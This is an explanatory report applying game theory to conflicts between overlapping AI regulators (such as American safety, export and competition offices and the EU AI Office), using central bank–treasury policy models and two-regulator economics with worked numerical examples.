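# Conflict between overlapping AI regulators with different objectives

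## Who regulates an AI developer, and what a game between regulators is

Public authorities with different tasks often have power over the same AI developer. A safety office may want to test a model for longer while a trade office wants it on sale abroad. If each authority decides separately, its decision affects the others' choices, and the combined result can be one that none of them would have chosen. The result can also be better, since a second office sometimes catches what the first missed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish these cases. This report uses "authority" and "regulator" interchangeably for any public body with power over AI developers or models, including ministries and security agencies.

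### The authorities over one company

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is one of the few frontier firms, which build the most capable AI models of the day. Both American and European authorities can regulate it.

The American safety tester is CAISSI, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it has more than one aim.

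CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic has had one since 2024, and a spokesperson described it as ongoing in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it creates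 no mandatory licence. CAISI therefore cannot stop a release, and its findings matter only to the extent that the company, or an authority with stronger powers, acts on them.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, aims for a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models wherever they have their headquarters, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* counts Anthropic among them. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to take mitigation measures or to restrict,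 withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to begin with talks, which the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American agency that can act on Anthropic in competition matters. The FTC describes its two missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. A memo by the FTC (2025) sets out its powers. It can compel documents and testimony, and demand written answers for a general study even where it suspects no violation. Parties to a large merger must notify it and wait before closing. It can ask a court for an injunction, and a company that breaks one of its final orders owes civil penalties. Because the stronger remedies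 require an administrative judge or a court, the FTC generally moves more slowly than an office that can act by letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office, sits in the Commerce Department under the same secretary as CAISSI. Its statement of principles makes national security its "paramount concern" but warns against hurting the competitiveness of American industry for no appreciable gain in security. The export-control statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Statement of policy*, strikes a similar balance: officials may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". The bureau mainly acts by requiring licences. It can require them for a whole class of goods by regulation, or for one company through an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence for a given export. Harvard Law Review's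 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains these letters, which the department first used on AI models, those of Anthropic, in June 2026. Lawyers doubt that the power extends that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the bureau's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote access to cloud software as not an export. A developer may therefore be unsure which authorities it answers to.

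The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a customer that can buy from Anthropic or decline to. By statute, it can also exclude a supplier from procurements that involve national security systems, in order to reduce supply-chain risk. Such systems include those used for intelligence, for the command of forces, or inside weapons, according to a separate note by Mayer Brown (2026). The department may also direct its contractors to leave the supplier out of subcontracts for those systems, according to the statute on govinfo. It may not force anyone to divest from the company, according to the legal journal Just Security.

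National data-protection authorities are another kind of regulator. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which protects people's rights over their personal data, including when a private developer uses it. They can order a company to stop processing such data, which for an AI developer may mean the text it trains on or its users' conversations, and can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Supervisor has a separate role under the AI Act and oversees only the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

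### Three forms of overlap

Legal scholars use "overlap" narrowly. *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) defines two bodies as overlapping only if they share both a subject and a function, for instance if both set standards for the same product. By that test, the export office and the competition agency hardly overlap. A wider definition suits a study of conflict better, so here jurisdictions overlap when two or more authorities can lawfully act on the same firm, model or conduct. The effect of an overlap depends heavily on how the authorities' separate decisions combine.

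In one arrangement, a developer needs the approval of every authority, so each holds a veto. When many bodies can each block an activity, too little of it may happen, which economists call an anticommons. An authority can hold a veto even if it doesn't issue permits. For example, if one authority can withhold an export licence and another can order a model off the market, the developer needs the first to grant the licence and the second not to intervene.

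In other cases, approval from any one authority is enough, so the developer can apply to the one it expects to be most lenient.

Suppose three authorities review a model, and each makes a mistake one time in ten, independently of the others. If all three must approve, a sound model gets through only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a dangerous one gets through 0.1% of the time. If one approval is enough, a sound model almost always gets through, but a dangerous one does so 27% of the time. Real authorities that read the same test report will tend to make the same mistakes, which narrows the gap between the two rules.

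The effect of requiring every authority's consent also depends on whether they are consenting to the developer's actions or to regulation. When any one authority can *stop* a developer, the developer in effect needs the consent of all of them. It faces several possible vetoes, but the public may see the overlap as a safety net. Camacho and Glicksman note that overlap keeps one body's inaction from leaving a harm unattended, which is especially appealing where harms are costly or irreversible. They weigh this against duplicated work and the risk of contradictory rules. If the authorities must instead agree among themselves before any of them can *regulate*, the danger is that nobody acts.

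In the remaining form of overlap, each authority controls a different instrument that affects the same outcome, and none approves or vetoes anything on behalf of the rest. A defence ministry's purchases, a competition agency's merger decision and an export office's licences all change how much money a developer has, and so how much it can spend on computing power or on safety research. The authorities may not even think they are regulating the same thing. A cross-effect is the effect of one authority's instrument on an outcome that another authority cares about.

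### A small game

Game-theoretic models of AI regulation often include only one regulator. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), the players are users, developers and a single player representing all regulators. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has one regulator, which sets minimum safety levels for the maker of a general model, the specialist firm that adapts it, or both. These games can show how firms respond to a rule, but they cannot represent a safety office and a trade office that want different rules.

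In an invented example, a safety office decides whether a new model gets a short test or a long one. An export office decides whether the developer gets a narrow licence, for a few vetted foreign customers, or a wide one. Each cell below lists the safety office's loss first and the export office's second, so smaller numbers are better.

| | Narrow licence | Wide licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Short test** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
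| **Long test** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The safety office worries about misuse. If the licence covers only a few vetted customers, it prefers a short test, which is enough, because a long one ties up scarce staff. If the licence is wide, it prefers the long test. The export office, in this example, cares mainly about sales abroad, so it always prefers the wide licence and is worse off with a long test, which delays those sales.

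An authority's ideal point is the combination of test and licence it would choose if it made both decisions. The safety office's ideal point is a short test with a narrow licence, and the export office's is a short test with a wide licence. An authority's best response is the choice that gives it the smallest loss, given what the other authority does. The safety office's best response is a short test if the licence is narrow and a long test if it is wide. The export office's best response is a wide licence whether the test is short or long.

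When each office plays its best response to the other, the result is the long test with the wide licence, and each office has a loss of 2. This is the Nash outcome, because neither office can do better by changing only its own choice. The offices end up with a long test even though both ideal points have a short one. The joint optimum, the cell with the smallest combined loss, is the short test with the narrow licence. Its combined loss is 1, compared with 4 at the Nash outcome, and both offices are better off. It matches the safety office's ideal point only because of the numbers in this example. When instruments vary by degree, such as the length of a test or the size of a fine, the joint optimum usually lies between the two ideal points, as in the game between a central bank and a treasury.

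If one office moves first, it is the leader and the other is the follower, and the result is called a Stackelberg outcome, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the safety office leads, the outcome doesn't change. The export office responds to either test with a wide licence, so the safety office picks the long test. If the export office leads, it can foresee that the safety office will respond to a narrow licence with a short test. It therefore grants a narrow licence and loses 1 instead of 2, and the two offices reach the joint optimum without an agreement.

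This works only if the export office keeps to its choice. Once the short test is over, the office would gain by widening the licence, which cuts its loss from 1 to 0 and gives the safety office the worst result in the table. A safety office that expects this will run the long test from the start. The leader therefore needs commitment (a way to bind itself in advance) rather than discretion (deciding case by case). A published rule that takes months to amend comes closer to commitment than a letter the sender can revise next week. Under the BIS principles, officials should apply rules consistently and with respect for precedent, though a statement of principles binds an office less tightly than a statute.

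Whether an authority benefits from going first also depends on the size of the losses. If the export office lost 0.5 instead of 2 under the long test with the wide licence, it would gain nothing by going first with a narrow licence. It would also refuse to move to the joint optimum unless the safety office offered something in return, because its own loss there would be 1, even though the combined loss would be lower.

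### Worse for whom?

The claim that separate decisions do worse than a joint one requires a measure of outcomes. One measure is the sum of the authorities' own losses, as in the table. The other is public welfare, which counts the gains and losses of everyone the decisions affect, including users, rival firms and bystanders not covered by any authority's mandate.

By the first measure, the authorities' total loss, a perfectly joint decision can never do worse than separate ones, because the joint optimum is by definition the combination of decisions with the smallest total. An analyst can therefore find a benefit from rivalry between the authorities only by also considering the public's welfare.

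The two yardsticks can rank the outcomes differently. Suppose that the long test would also uncover a flaw that exposes customers to fraud, which neither office is tasked with preventing, and that many people would benefit from the wide licence. The Nash outcome, with its combined loss of 4, may then be the best cell for the public. An agreement between the two offices on the short test and the narrow licence would please both but leave everyone else worse off, much as a price agreement pleases the firms that make it. Camacho and Glicksman cite research in which competition between authorities guards against collusion and groupthink, and overlap lowers the risk of capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. With overlap, a developer that wants a lenient rule has to win over two offices. But if there is no flaw to find and the wide licence brings the public little, the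 long test only causes delay, and the joint decision is better by both yardsticks.

Neither is easy to apply. Mandates seldom set out how to trade one aim against another. Under the export office's principles, security comes first and officials must also consider competitiveness, but the principles don't specify how many lost sales a given gain in security is worth. The losses in a model of two regulators therefore depend partly on the modeller's assumptions. Measuring public welfare requires evidence on outcomes, such as prices, accidents and how long people waited for a useful product, and somebody must still decide how to weigh a month's delay against a small chance of disaster.

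## The central bank and the treasury: how two authorities can both miss their aims

In the small game between a safety office and an export office, the two ended up with a result neither wanted. A central bank and a treasury can have the same problem, because they steer one economy with different tools and aims. The central bank sets interest rates or the money supply, and the treasury sets spending and taxes. Each tool affects both output and inflation, so neither authority can pursue its aim without disturbing the other's. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when two well-meaning authorities will do badly together and what would fix it, which is why the theory matters for AI regulation.

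### Two tools and two outcomes

Dixit and Lambertini (2001), in *Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions and Commitment Versus Discretion in a Monetary Union*, modelled the euro area, where one central bank serves many countries and each government keeps its own budget. For a single country, the model comes down to two equations:

- Output = natural output + a × fiscal expansion + b × (inflation − expected inflation)
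- Inflation = monetary expansion + c × fiscal expansion

Natural output is the level the economy reaches without help from policy. The treasury chooses the fiscal expansion, which can be extra spending, a subsidy or a tax cut, and the central bank chooses the monetary expansion. The numbers a, b and c measure how strong each effect is, and in the main case all are positive. The b term appears because firms fix some prices in advance, so output rises for a while when inflation is higher than they expected.

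Each authority has an ideal level of output and an ideal level of inflation. Its loss is half the squared distance of inflation from its ideal, plus a weight times half the squared distance of output from its ideal. Because the distances are squared, doubling a miss quadruples its contribution to the loss. Dixit and Lambertini assume that the central bank is more conservative than the treasury, meaning that its ideal levels of output and inflation are both lower and it puts no more weight on output than the treasury does.

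Suppose, for example, that a, b, c and both weights equal 1. Suppose also that the bank wants output 1% above its natural level and inflation of 2%, while the treasury wants output 2% above that level and inflation of 3%. Their targets for output and inflation each differ by only one percentage point.

The bank tightens or loosens until a further change would gain it nothing. With these numbers, an extra point of monetary expansion adds one point each to inflation and output, so the bank stops where its misses on the two targets cancel, which is where output and inflation add up to 3. An extra point of fiscal expansion adds one point to inflation and two to output (one directly and one through the unexpected inflation), so the treasury stops where twice output plus inflation equals 7. Both conditions hold only when output is 4% above its natural level and inflation is −1%, which is the Nash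 outcome. Output is then higher than either authority wants, and inflation is lower. The bank's loss is 9 and the treasury's is 10. If the bank had let the treasury reach its ideal point, the bank's loss would have been 1.

Both authorities miss their aims because each keeps reacting to the other. The treasury spends to raise output above the level the bank likes, which pushes up prices, and the bank tightens in response. Firms foresee the tightening and build it into their prices, so it lowers inflation without holding output down. Inflation then falls below the treasury's ideal, which gives the treasury even less reason to stop spending. In the example, the treasury ends up expanding by 4 points while the bank contracts by 5. Output is high, but Dixit and Lambertini point out that people have too little leisure in this outcome, and that it can lead to excessive debt and higher interest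 rates later.

### Who should move first

If the bank moves first, it can foresee the treasury's reply and choose the point on the treasury's best-response line that suits it best. In the example, this gives output of 2.2% and inflation of 2.6%. The bank's loss falls from 9 to 0.9, and the treasury's from 10 to 0.1. If the treasury leads instead, the outcome with these particular numbers is exactly the bank's ideal point, and the treasury's loss is still only 1. In both cases the leader holds back because it knows how the other authority would respond if it pushed harder. Dixit and Lambertini conclude that leadership by either authority gives less extreme results than simultaneous moves.

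Treasury leadership does better in a richer model. Lambertini (2005), in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions with a Conservative Central Bank*, derived the public's welfare from that of households, so she could rank outcomes by their effect on the public as well as on the two authorities. She simulated the economy under 4,000 random draws of its underlying conditions, and treasury leadership did best of the three arrangements in every version she tried. In the main version, output under treasury leadership would have to fall by 0.57% before the public was as badly off as in the Nash outcome. Central bank leadership did about as well as the Nash outcome in the main version, worse when the bank's inflation target was too strict, and better when the bank put only a third as much weight on output as the treasury did.

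The difference arises because the treasury, which tends to overspend in this model, spends less when it moves first, since it expects the bank to respond to a burst of spending by tightening. When the bank moves first, it does nothing to restrain the treasury. Which authority should lead therefore depends on which would curb its excesses in anticipation of the other's response.

### A promise that the other authority can undo

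Economists have long argued that a central bank gains from committing to a policy in advance. Suppose it promises low inflation. Once firms have set their prices, the bank can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than they expected. Firms anticipate this and raise their prices from the start, so inflation ends up higher and output is no higher. This problem is called time inconsistency, and the export office in the small game faced it when it was tempted to widen its licence after the short test. A bank that can commit to a rule avoids this problem, at least when nobody else makes policy.

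Dixit and Lambertini found that the benefit disappears if the treasury still decides case by case. The treasury knows the bank's rule when it acts, so the result always lies on the treasury's best-response line. In the example, each point of inflation the bank removes along that line brings half a point of extra output, which the bank doesn't want. A bank that moves first can already choose the point it prefers on the line, so announcing a rule long in advance doesn't improve its outcome. A safety office that publishes a fixed testing period for all new models would be in a similar position if a trade office could read the rule and then grant exemptions.

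By contrast, Dixit and Lambertini (2003), in *Interactions of Commitment and Discretion in Monetary and Fiscal Policies*, found that a treasury's commitment keeps its value even when the central bank decides case by case. Lambertini attributes this asymmetry to the authorities' different tools. In her model, public spending has a direct cost to the public because taxes pay for it, whereas monetary policy has no such cost. A committed treasury takes that cost into account and anticipates the bank's reply, which removes both authorities' temptations. This gives the best attainable result if the bank's inflation target is strict enough.

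Whether monetary commitment is useful depends on what the bank can promise. *Monetary Commitment and Fiscal Discretion* (2013) covers a game in which only the central bank can commit. If the bank can commit to responding to the treasury's behaviour, it can change the treasury's incentives enough to reach the result that both would get by committing together. Gnocchi and Lambertini (2016) studied the same kind of conditional promise in *Monetary Commitment and the Level of Public Debt*. In their model, public debt is lower and welfare is higher when the bank defends its inflation target more aggressively against the treasury's deviations. They also found that simple interest-rate rules do about as well as elaborate strategies, which is encouraging for authorities that have to write rules other people can follow.

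The outcome can also depend on how long each authority is bound by its policy. In *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Interaction With Various Degrees of Commitment*, by Libich, Hughes Hallett and Stehlík, each authority chooses whether to be disciplined and can reconsider only at fixed intervals. Suppose that the bank gets a payoff of 1 a year if both are disciplined, 0 if it stands firm against an undisciplined government, and 0.6 if it gives in. Suppose also that the government can change course every year and the bank every two years. If the bank stands firm, it gets 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, after the government becomes disciplined. Giving in from the start brings a total of 1.2, so the bank gives in, although it is bound for twice as long as the government. If the bank were bound for three years, it would get 2 by standing firm and 1.8 by giving in, so it would stand firm.

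In the ordinary Stackelberg model, whoever moves first wins this kind of contest, but the model leaves out the harm a party suffers by holding out. Libich and colleagues add that no commitment, however long, helps if the government prefers indiscipline whatever the bank does. This is a reason to doubt that a regulator with a slow, binding rule will automatically prevail over one that can act by letter. The regulator with the binding rule must also be able to withstand the conflict until the other gives way.

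### Shared targets or separate ones

The problem disappears if the two authorities want the same outcome. Suppose both want output of 2% and inflation of 2%. Even if the bank cares mostly about inflation and the treasury mostly about output, neither has any reason to move away from a point where both goals are met. Dixit and Lambertini (2003), in *Symbiosis of Monetary and Fiscal Policies in a Monetary Union*, prove this for a union of any number of countries. The authorities reach their shared ideal whichever moves first, whether or not the bank can commit to a policy in advance, and even if the governments don't coordinate their budgets. The harm in this model comes from disagreement over the levels to aim for.

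Under a rule that economists associate with the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, policymakers need at least as many independent instruments as independent targets. A union of n countries with n output goals and one common inflation goal meets this condition, because it has n budgets and one monetary policy. When the bank and the treasury disagree, they have two output targets and two inflation targets but only two instruments. No combination of policies can satisfy both, and each authority keeps using its instrument to pursue its own targets while the other pushes the economy away from them.

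Two authorities can also agree on the wrong targets. In the 2001 and *Symbiosis* models, the treasury can bring output to its ideal level, and neither authority is tempted to surprise firms. Lambertini instead assumes that public spending is costly in itself, so closing the whole gap between actual and efficient output isn't worthwhile. Both authorities then remain tempted to raise output by surprise. If they share the public's preferences, firms expect the surprises, so output ends up at its natural level and inflation is too high.

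She finds two designs that work without commitment by either side. In one, both authorities have the same targets, including an inflation target deliberately set below the public's ideal to offset the temptation to inflate. In the other, the bank considers only inflation, and the treasury considers only output and the cost of its own spending. The treasury's output target must then be below the efficient level, unless the treasury moves first. The same two remedies appear in the 2003 article on commitment and discretion. Both designs require someone above the two authorities, such as a legislature, to write their mandates carefully.

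### The miss can go either way

Conflicting authorities do badly in all of these models, but the direction in which they miss differs. The Nash outcome has too much output and too little inflation in the 2001 model, but too little output and prices that are too high in the 2003 article. *Inflation Conservatism and Monetary-Fiscal Policy Interactions* restates the 2003 result as inflation and unemployment both above the social optimum. Lambertini's 2005 model again has high output and low inflation, but the outcome lies beyond both authorities' goals only under some conditions. *Fiscal Policy in a Monetary Union* (Lambertini, Levine and Pearlman, 2007) also finds high output and low inflation for a union with a conservative central bank.

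Lambertini attributes the contrast to the effects of the treasury's tool. In the 2003 article, the tool is a production subsidy, which raises output and lowers prices. The treasury grants too little of it, output falls short, and the bank loosens policy to compensate, which raises inflation. In her own model, the tool is public spending, which raises both output and prices. The treasury spends too much and the bank tightens. Predicting which way two AI regulators will miss their aims therefore requires knowing both those aims and how each regulator's tool affects the outcomes the other cares about.

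### A safety authority and a trade authority

The same reasoning applies to two hypothetical AI regulators. A safety authority sets access restrictions u, such as limits on who may use a model. A trade authority sets testing relief v, the amount by which it loosens testing rules to get models to market sooner. Both care about two outcomes: availability x (how widely people can use a model) and assurance y (how confident they can be that it is safe).

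- x = 2.5 − u + kv
- y = 2.5 + ku − v

Each unit of restriction lowers availability by one unit and raises assurance by k units. Each unit of relief lowers assurance by one unit and raises availability by k units. The safety authority's ideal point (x, y) is (2, 3), and the trade authority's is (3, 2). Each authority's loss is the squared distance from its ideal point to the actual outcome.

To find the safety authority's best response, consider a tiny increase in u. It lowers x by that amount and raises y by k times as much, so the authority's loss stops falling when x − 2 = k(y − 3). Putting in the formulas for x and y gives

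u = [0.5(1 + k) + 2kv] / (1 + k²).

The game is symmetric, so the trade authority's best response is the same formula with u and v swapped. If k is 0.5, the two responses are u = 0.6 + 0.8v and v = 0.6 + 0.8u. When one authority raises its policy by one unit, the other raises its own by 0.8.

If both authorities start at zero, the safety authority first sets restrictions at 0.6. The trade authority responds with relief of 1.08, the safety authority raises restrictions to about 1.46, and the trade authority raises relief to about 1.77. The steps shrink and converge to u = v = 3. The outcome is then (1, 1), with less availability and less assurance than either authority wants, and each authority has a loss of 1² + 2² = 5.

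| Arrangement (k = 0.5) | Restrictions u | Relief v | Outcome (x, y) | Safety's loss | Trade's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash outcome | 3 | 3 | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Safety leads | 0.33 | 0.87 | (2.6, 1.8) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Trade leads | 0.87 | 0.33 | (1.8, 2.6) | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Joint optimum | 0 | 0 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety's ideal point | 0.33 | −0.33 | (2, 3) | 0 | 2 |

When the safety authority leads, the outcome lies closer to the *trade* authority's ideal point. The safety authority knows that each unit of restriction will bring 0.8 units of relief. The restriction adds 0.5 to assurance and the relief takes away 0.8, so tightening access would leave the model less well tested overall. It therefore restricts access only a little.

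Each authority would rather follow than lead. According to *Fiscal and monetary policy interactions* (Saulo, Rego and Divino, 2013), the economists Lambertini and Rovelli reached the same conclusion about central banks and treasuries in 2003. They also found that either kind of leadership was preferable to the Nash outcome, in which neither leads. Each side therefore gains if one of them leads, but hopes the other will. If both wait too long and then act at once, they get the worst result in the table.

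By their own measures, both authorities would also do better under a law that put either of them in sole charge than they do in the race. If the safety authority gave up its say and the trade authority got its ideal point, the safety authority's loss would be 2 instead of 5.

The joint optimum has a lower total loss still, and neither authority uses its instrument there. But it is fragile. If the trade authority grants no relief, the safety authority can reduce its own loss from 0.5 to 0.05 by setting restrictions of 0.6, which raises the trade authority's loss to 1.85. An agreement to stay at the optimum needs enforcement, which a conditional rule of the kind in the 2013 paper on monetary commitment could provide. If the safety authority binds itself to impose no restrictions while relief stays at zero, and restrictions of 1 otherwise, the trade authority would lose at least 0.8 by breaking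 the agreement, so it prefers to keep relief at zero and lose 0.5. The safety authority's promise to impose nothing is harder to secure, because it would gain by breaking that promise as soon as the trade authority had kept its side.

Both repairs from monetary theory carry over, but separating tasks is less straightforward than sharing targets. If a legislature gives both authorities the target (2.5, 2.5), they reach it even if the safety authority puts twice as much weight on assurance as on availability. The obvious way to separate tasks is to make the safety authority responsible for assurance alone and the trade authority for availability alone, each with a target of 2.5. The target outcome is still a Nash outcome, but each authority has the weaker tool for its own job. If the trade authority grants 0.1 of relief by mistake, the safety authority needs 0.2 of restriction to restore assurance,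 the trade authority then needs 0.4 of relief to restore availability, and the error keeps growing. Errors shrink if each authority is instead responsible for the outcome its tool affects most, but in this game that would mean giving the safety authority an availability target, which few legislators would think of.

### How much the tools interfere

The size of the damage depends on k, the amount that each tool adds to the outcome its user wants more of.

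| k | Reply to one extra unit from the other | Nash values of u and v | Nash outcome (x, y) | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.11 | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | (1, 1) | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 14 | (−1, −1) | 25 |

At k = 0 each tool affects only one outcome and neither authority reacts to the other. The safety authority gets the availability it wants, the trade authority gets the level of assurance it wants, and each has to accept the other's choice. As k rises, each can undo more of what the other has done, so each responds more strongly. When each responds with 0.96 units for every unit the other moves, they escalate very far before stopping. At k = 1 the tools are exact opposites, in effect a single instrument that the authorities move in opposite directions. There is no Nash outcome because each authority wants to be half a unit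 ahead of the other, and both can't be.

When k is below about 0.27, the Nash loss is less than 2, and an authority does better by competing than by accepting the other's ideal point. Whether a conflict between regulators is bad enough to justify putting one of them in charge therefore depends on k, which someone would have to measure. In practice the race would also stop early, because an authority can't go further than a complete ban or a complete waiver of testing, and availability can't be negative.

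It's also possible that k is negative. Tight access limits might lower assurance by shutting out the independent researchers who find flaws, and skipping tests might lower availability by driving customers away from the models that skipped them. If k is −0.5, the Nash outcome is about (2.33, 2.33) and each authority loses 0.56, hardly more than at the joint optimum. Each authority uses its tool sparingly because the tool does some harm to the authority's own cause. If k is negative, policies that both authorities regard as trade-offs may cause much less conflict than they expect.

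### A simulation of Brazil

Saulo and colleagues simulated the same arrangements in a model of the Brazilian economy after the currency reform of 1994. In the model, the central bank sets the interest rate, the treasury sets government spending, and both try to limit swings in inflation and output. The researchers took most of the main parameters from earlier research, largely on Brazil, and calculated how much inflation, output, interest rates and spending would vary under each arrangement.

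In the paper's main calibration, the two authorities' combined loss is 2.84 in the Nash outcome and 2.04 under cooperation. It falls to 0.07 when the treasury leads and to 0.04 when the central bank leads. Central bank leadership gave the smallest loss in all nine tested combinations of two important parameters. This contradicts Lambertini's preference for treasury leadership, and the paper connects it with evidence that monetary policy dominated fiscal policy in Brazil in those years.

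The simulation's ranking of cooperation is somewhat suspect, because the joint optimum has the smallest combined loss by definition. Here the loss under cooperation is about 55 times the loss under central bank leadership, and in one of the nine combinations it is even larger than the Nash loss, 2.73 against 1.57. The method probably explains much of this. The paper solves the leadership cases with one numerical technique and simulates the Nash and cooperative cases with another. It also squares the weights when adding up the final losses, so the cooperating authorities minimise a different total from the one in the comparison. The simulation therefore gives reasonable support for leadership over simultaneous moves, which the theory also predicts, but weak support for leadership over cooperation.

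### When cooperation backfires

Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*, made a serious argument that cooperation between authorities can make things worse, and it doesn't depend on a particular choice of numbers. He considered central banks in different countries. Each bank would like more employment than its economy naturally provides, and workers know this when they settle their wages.

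When a central bank acting alone creates extra money, employment and prices rise. Its currency also loses value, which makes imports more expensive and raises prices further. This further rise usefully discourages the bank from expanding. When two banks expand together, the exchange rate between them doesn't move, so expansion seems to raise prices less and both banks have more reason to do it. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages in advance. Employment ends up no higher than before, while prices are higher than if the banks had acted separately. If an extra point of employment raises prices by 0.4 points through ordinary channels and 0.2 through the exchange rate, the model's formulas give a rise in prices that is a third smaller without cooperation than with it.

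In this argument, the banks form a coalition that excludes the workers, whose expectations determine the result. Kehoe (1986), in *International Policy Cooperation May Be Undesirable*, gave another counterexample to the view that cooperation is always desirable. The *Symbiosis* paper cites a similar result within a monetary union, where governments can reduce welfare by coordinating their budgets before the central bank acts, because coordination strengthens their position against the bank.

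Carraro and Giavazzi (1988), in *Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?*, objected that Rogoff had compared cooperation with an alternative that would never happen. Once workers have fixed their wages, two central banks do better by cooperating, whatever those wages are. Workers know this, so they set wages expecting cooperation. Carraro and Giavazzi accept that everyone might be better off if the banks didn't cooperate, but before workers set wages, the banks would have to make a binding promise not to cooperate. If they could make such promises, they could do even better by promising not to expand the money supply. Preventing cooperation could also do harm when unexpected shocks occur. Krolzig (1997), in *International Monetary Policy Coordination and Credibility Under Incomplete Information*, found that Rogoff's result fails if the public isn't sure whether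 policymakers can keep international agreements.

Neither reply changes the fact that cooperation can strengthen a temptation that rivalry had limited. AI regulators could face the same problem with developers. Suppose developers decide how much to spend on safety before the authorities decide whether to allow their models' release. Both authorities announce strict tests, but once a useful model is finished, both would like to waive some of them. If they decide separately, the trade authority knows that the safety authority may respond to a waiver by restricting access. This makes waivers less useful to the trade authority, so developers expect fewer of them. If the authorities decide together, they can agree to waive tests and leave access open, and developers who expect this will spend less on safety from the start. A joint office would then need a binding testing rule more than separate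 authorities would. It would have further reasons to want one if a developer knew more about its model than the office did, as the firm does in the models of two regulators over one firm.

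## Two regulators over one firm: when splitting authority costs and when it pays

A regulated firm usually knows things that its regulators don't, such as how much it would cost to make a product safer. An AI developer knows how long a serious test takes, what its earlier tests found and which safeguards it could add cheaply. Two authorities over the same developer therefore compete for its information as well as over the outcome, and the developer decides what to tell each of them. Economists have found that dividing authority over such a firm sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, depending on assumptions that AI developers only partly meet.

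### What a firm gains from knowing its own costs

Suppose a regulator pays a developer to run rounds of safety tests. One round is worth 9 to the regulator, two are worth 16, three 21 and four 24. Each round costs 2 for half of developers and 4 for the other half, and only the developer knows its own cost.

A regulator that knew each developer's costs would ask a low-cost developer for four rounds and a high-cost one for three, and would pay each what it spent. If the regulator doesn't know the costs, a low-cost developer could claim to be a high-cost one, run three rounds for a payment of 12, spend 6 and keep 6. To get it to report its costs honestly, the regulator has to let it keep that 6 anyway. Economists call this extra profit an informational rent. The regulator can reduce the rent by asking high-cost developers for fewer rounds, because a low-cost developer then gains less by claiming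 to be one.

| Rounds asked of a high-cost developer | Rent left to a low-cost developer | Regulator's average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 |

Two rounds is the best choice available while the firm keeps its secret, even though a third would be worth more than it costs. Economists call this compromise the second best. AI regulators rarely pay for tests, but an earlier release date or a government contract can serve the same purpose.

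### An agency that moves first

Baron's *Noncooperative Regulation of a Nonlocalized Externality* (1985) models two regulators over one power company, using the case of acid rain. Power plants in the American Midwest polluted the Northeast, so Midwestern customers paid for cleaner plants while people in the Northeast benefited. In the model, the Environmental Protection Agency acts for the Northeast and moves first, by regulating pollution. A utilities commission acts for the customers and sets the price that the company, a monopolist, may charge. Only the company knows how well its methods of cutting pollution work.

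The agency gains from leading. According to the summary in Thanacoody's *Essays in Regulatory Economics* (2022), the agency sets a stricter standard and extracts more of the company's rent, and the commission has to allow higher prices to keep the company producing.

The effect on prices would appear even if the company had no secret. Suppose one to five units of cleaning are worth a total of 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 to the Northeast, and each unit adds 4 to Midwestern bills. An authority that counted both groups equally would choose three units, for a net gain of 9. The agency ignores the bills and chooses five. Compared with three units, the Northeast gains 4 more and Midwestern customers pay 8 more. The commission can't hold prices down, because the company would stop supplying power if the price didn't cover its costs.

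If the commission moved first and could hold to its price, it could do the same to the agency by setting a price too low to cover cleaning, which would force the agency to choose between dirty power and no power. Leading is an advantage here, whereas the safety and trade authorities in the earlier game each preferred to follow because a follower could undo much of what the leader had done. As a follower, Baron's commission can't do that without losing the firm.

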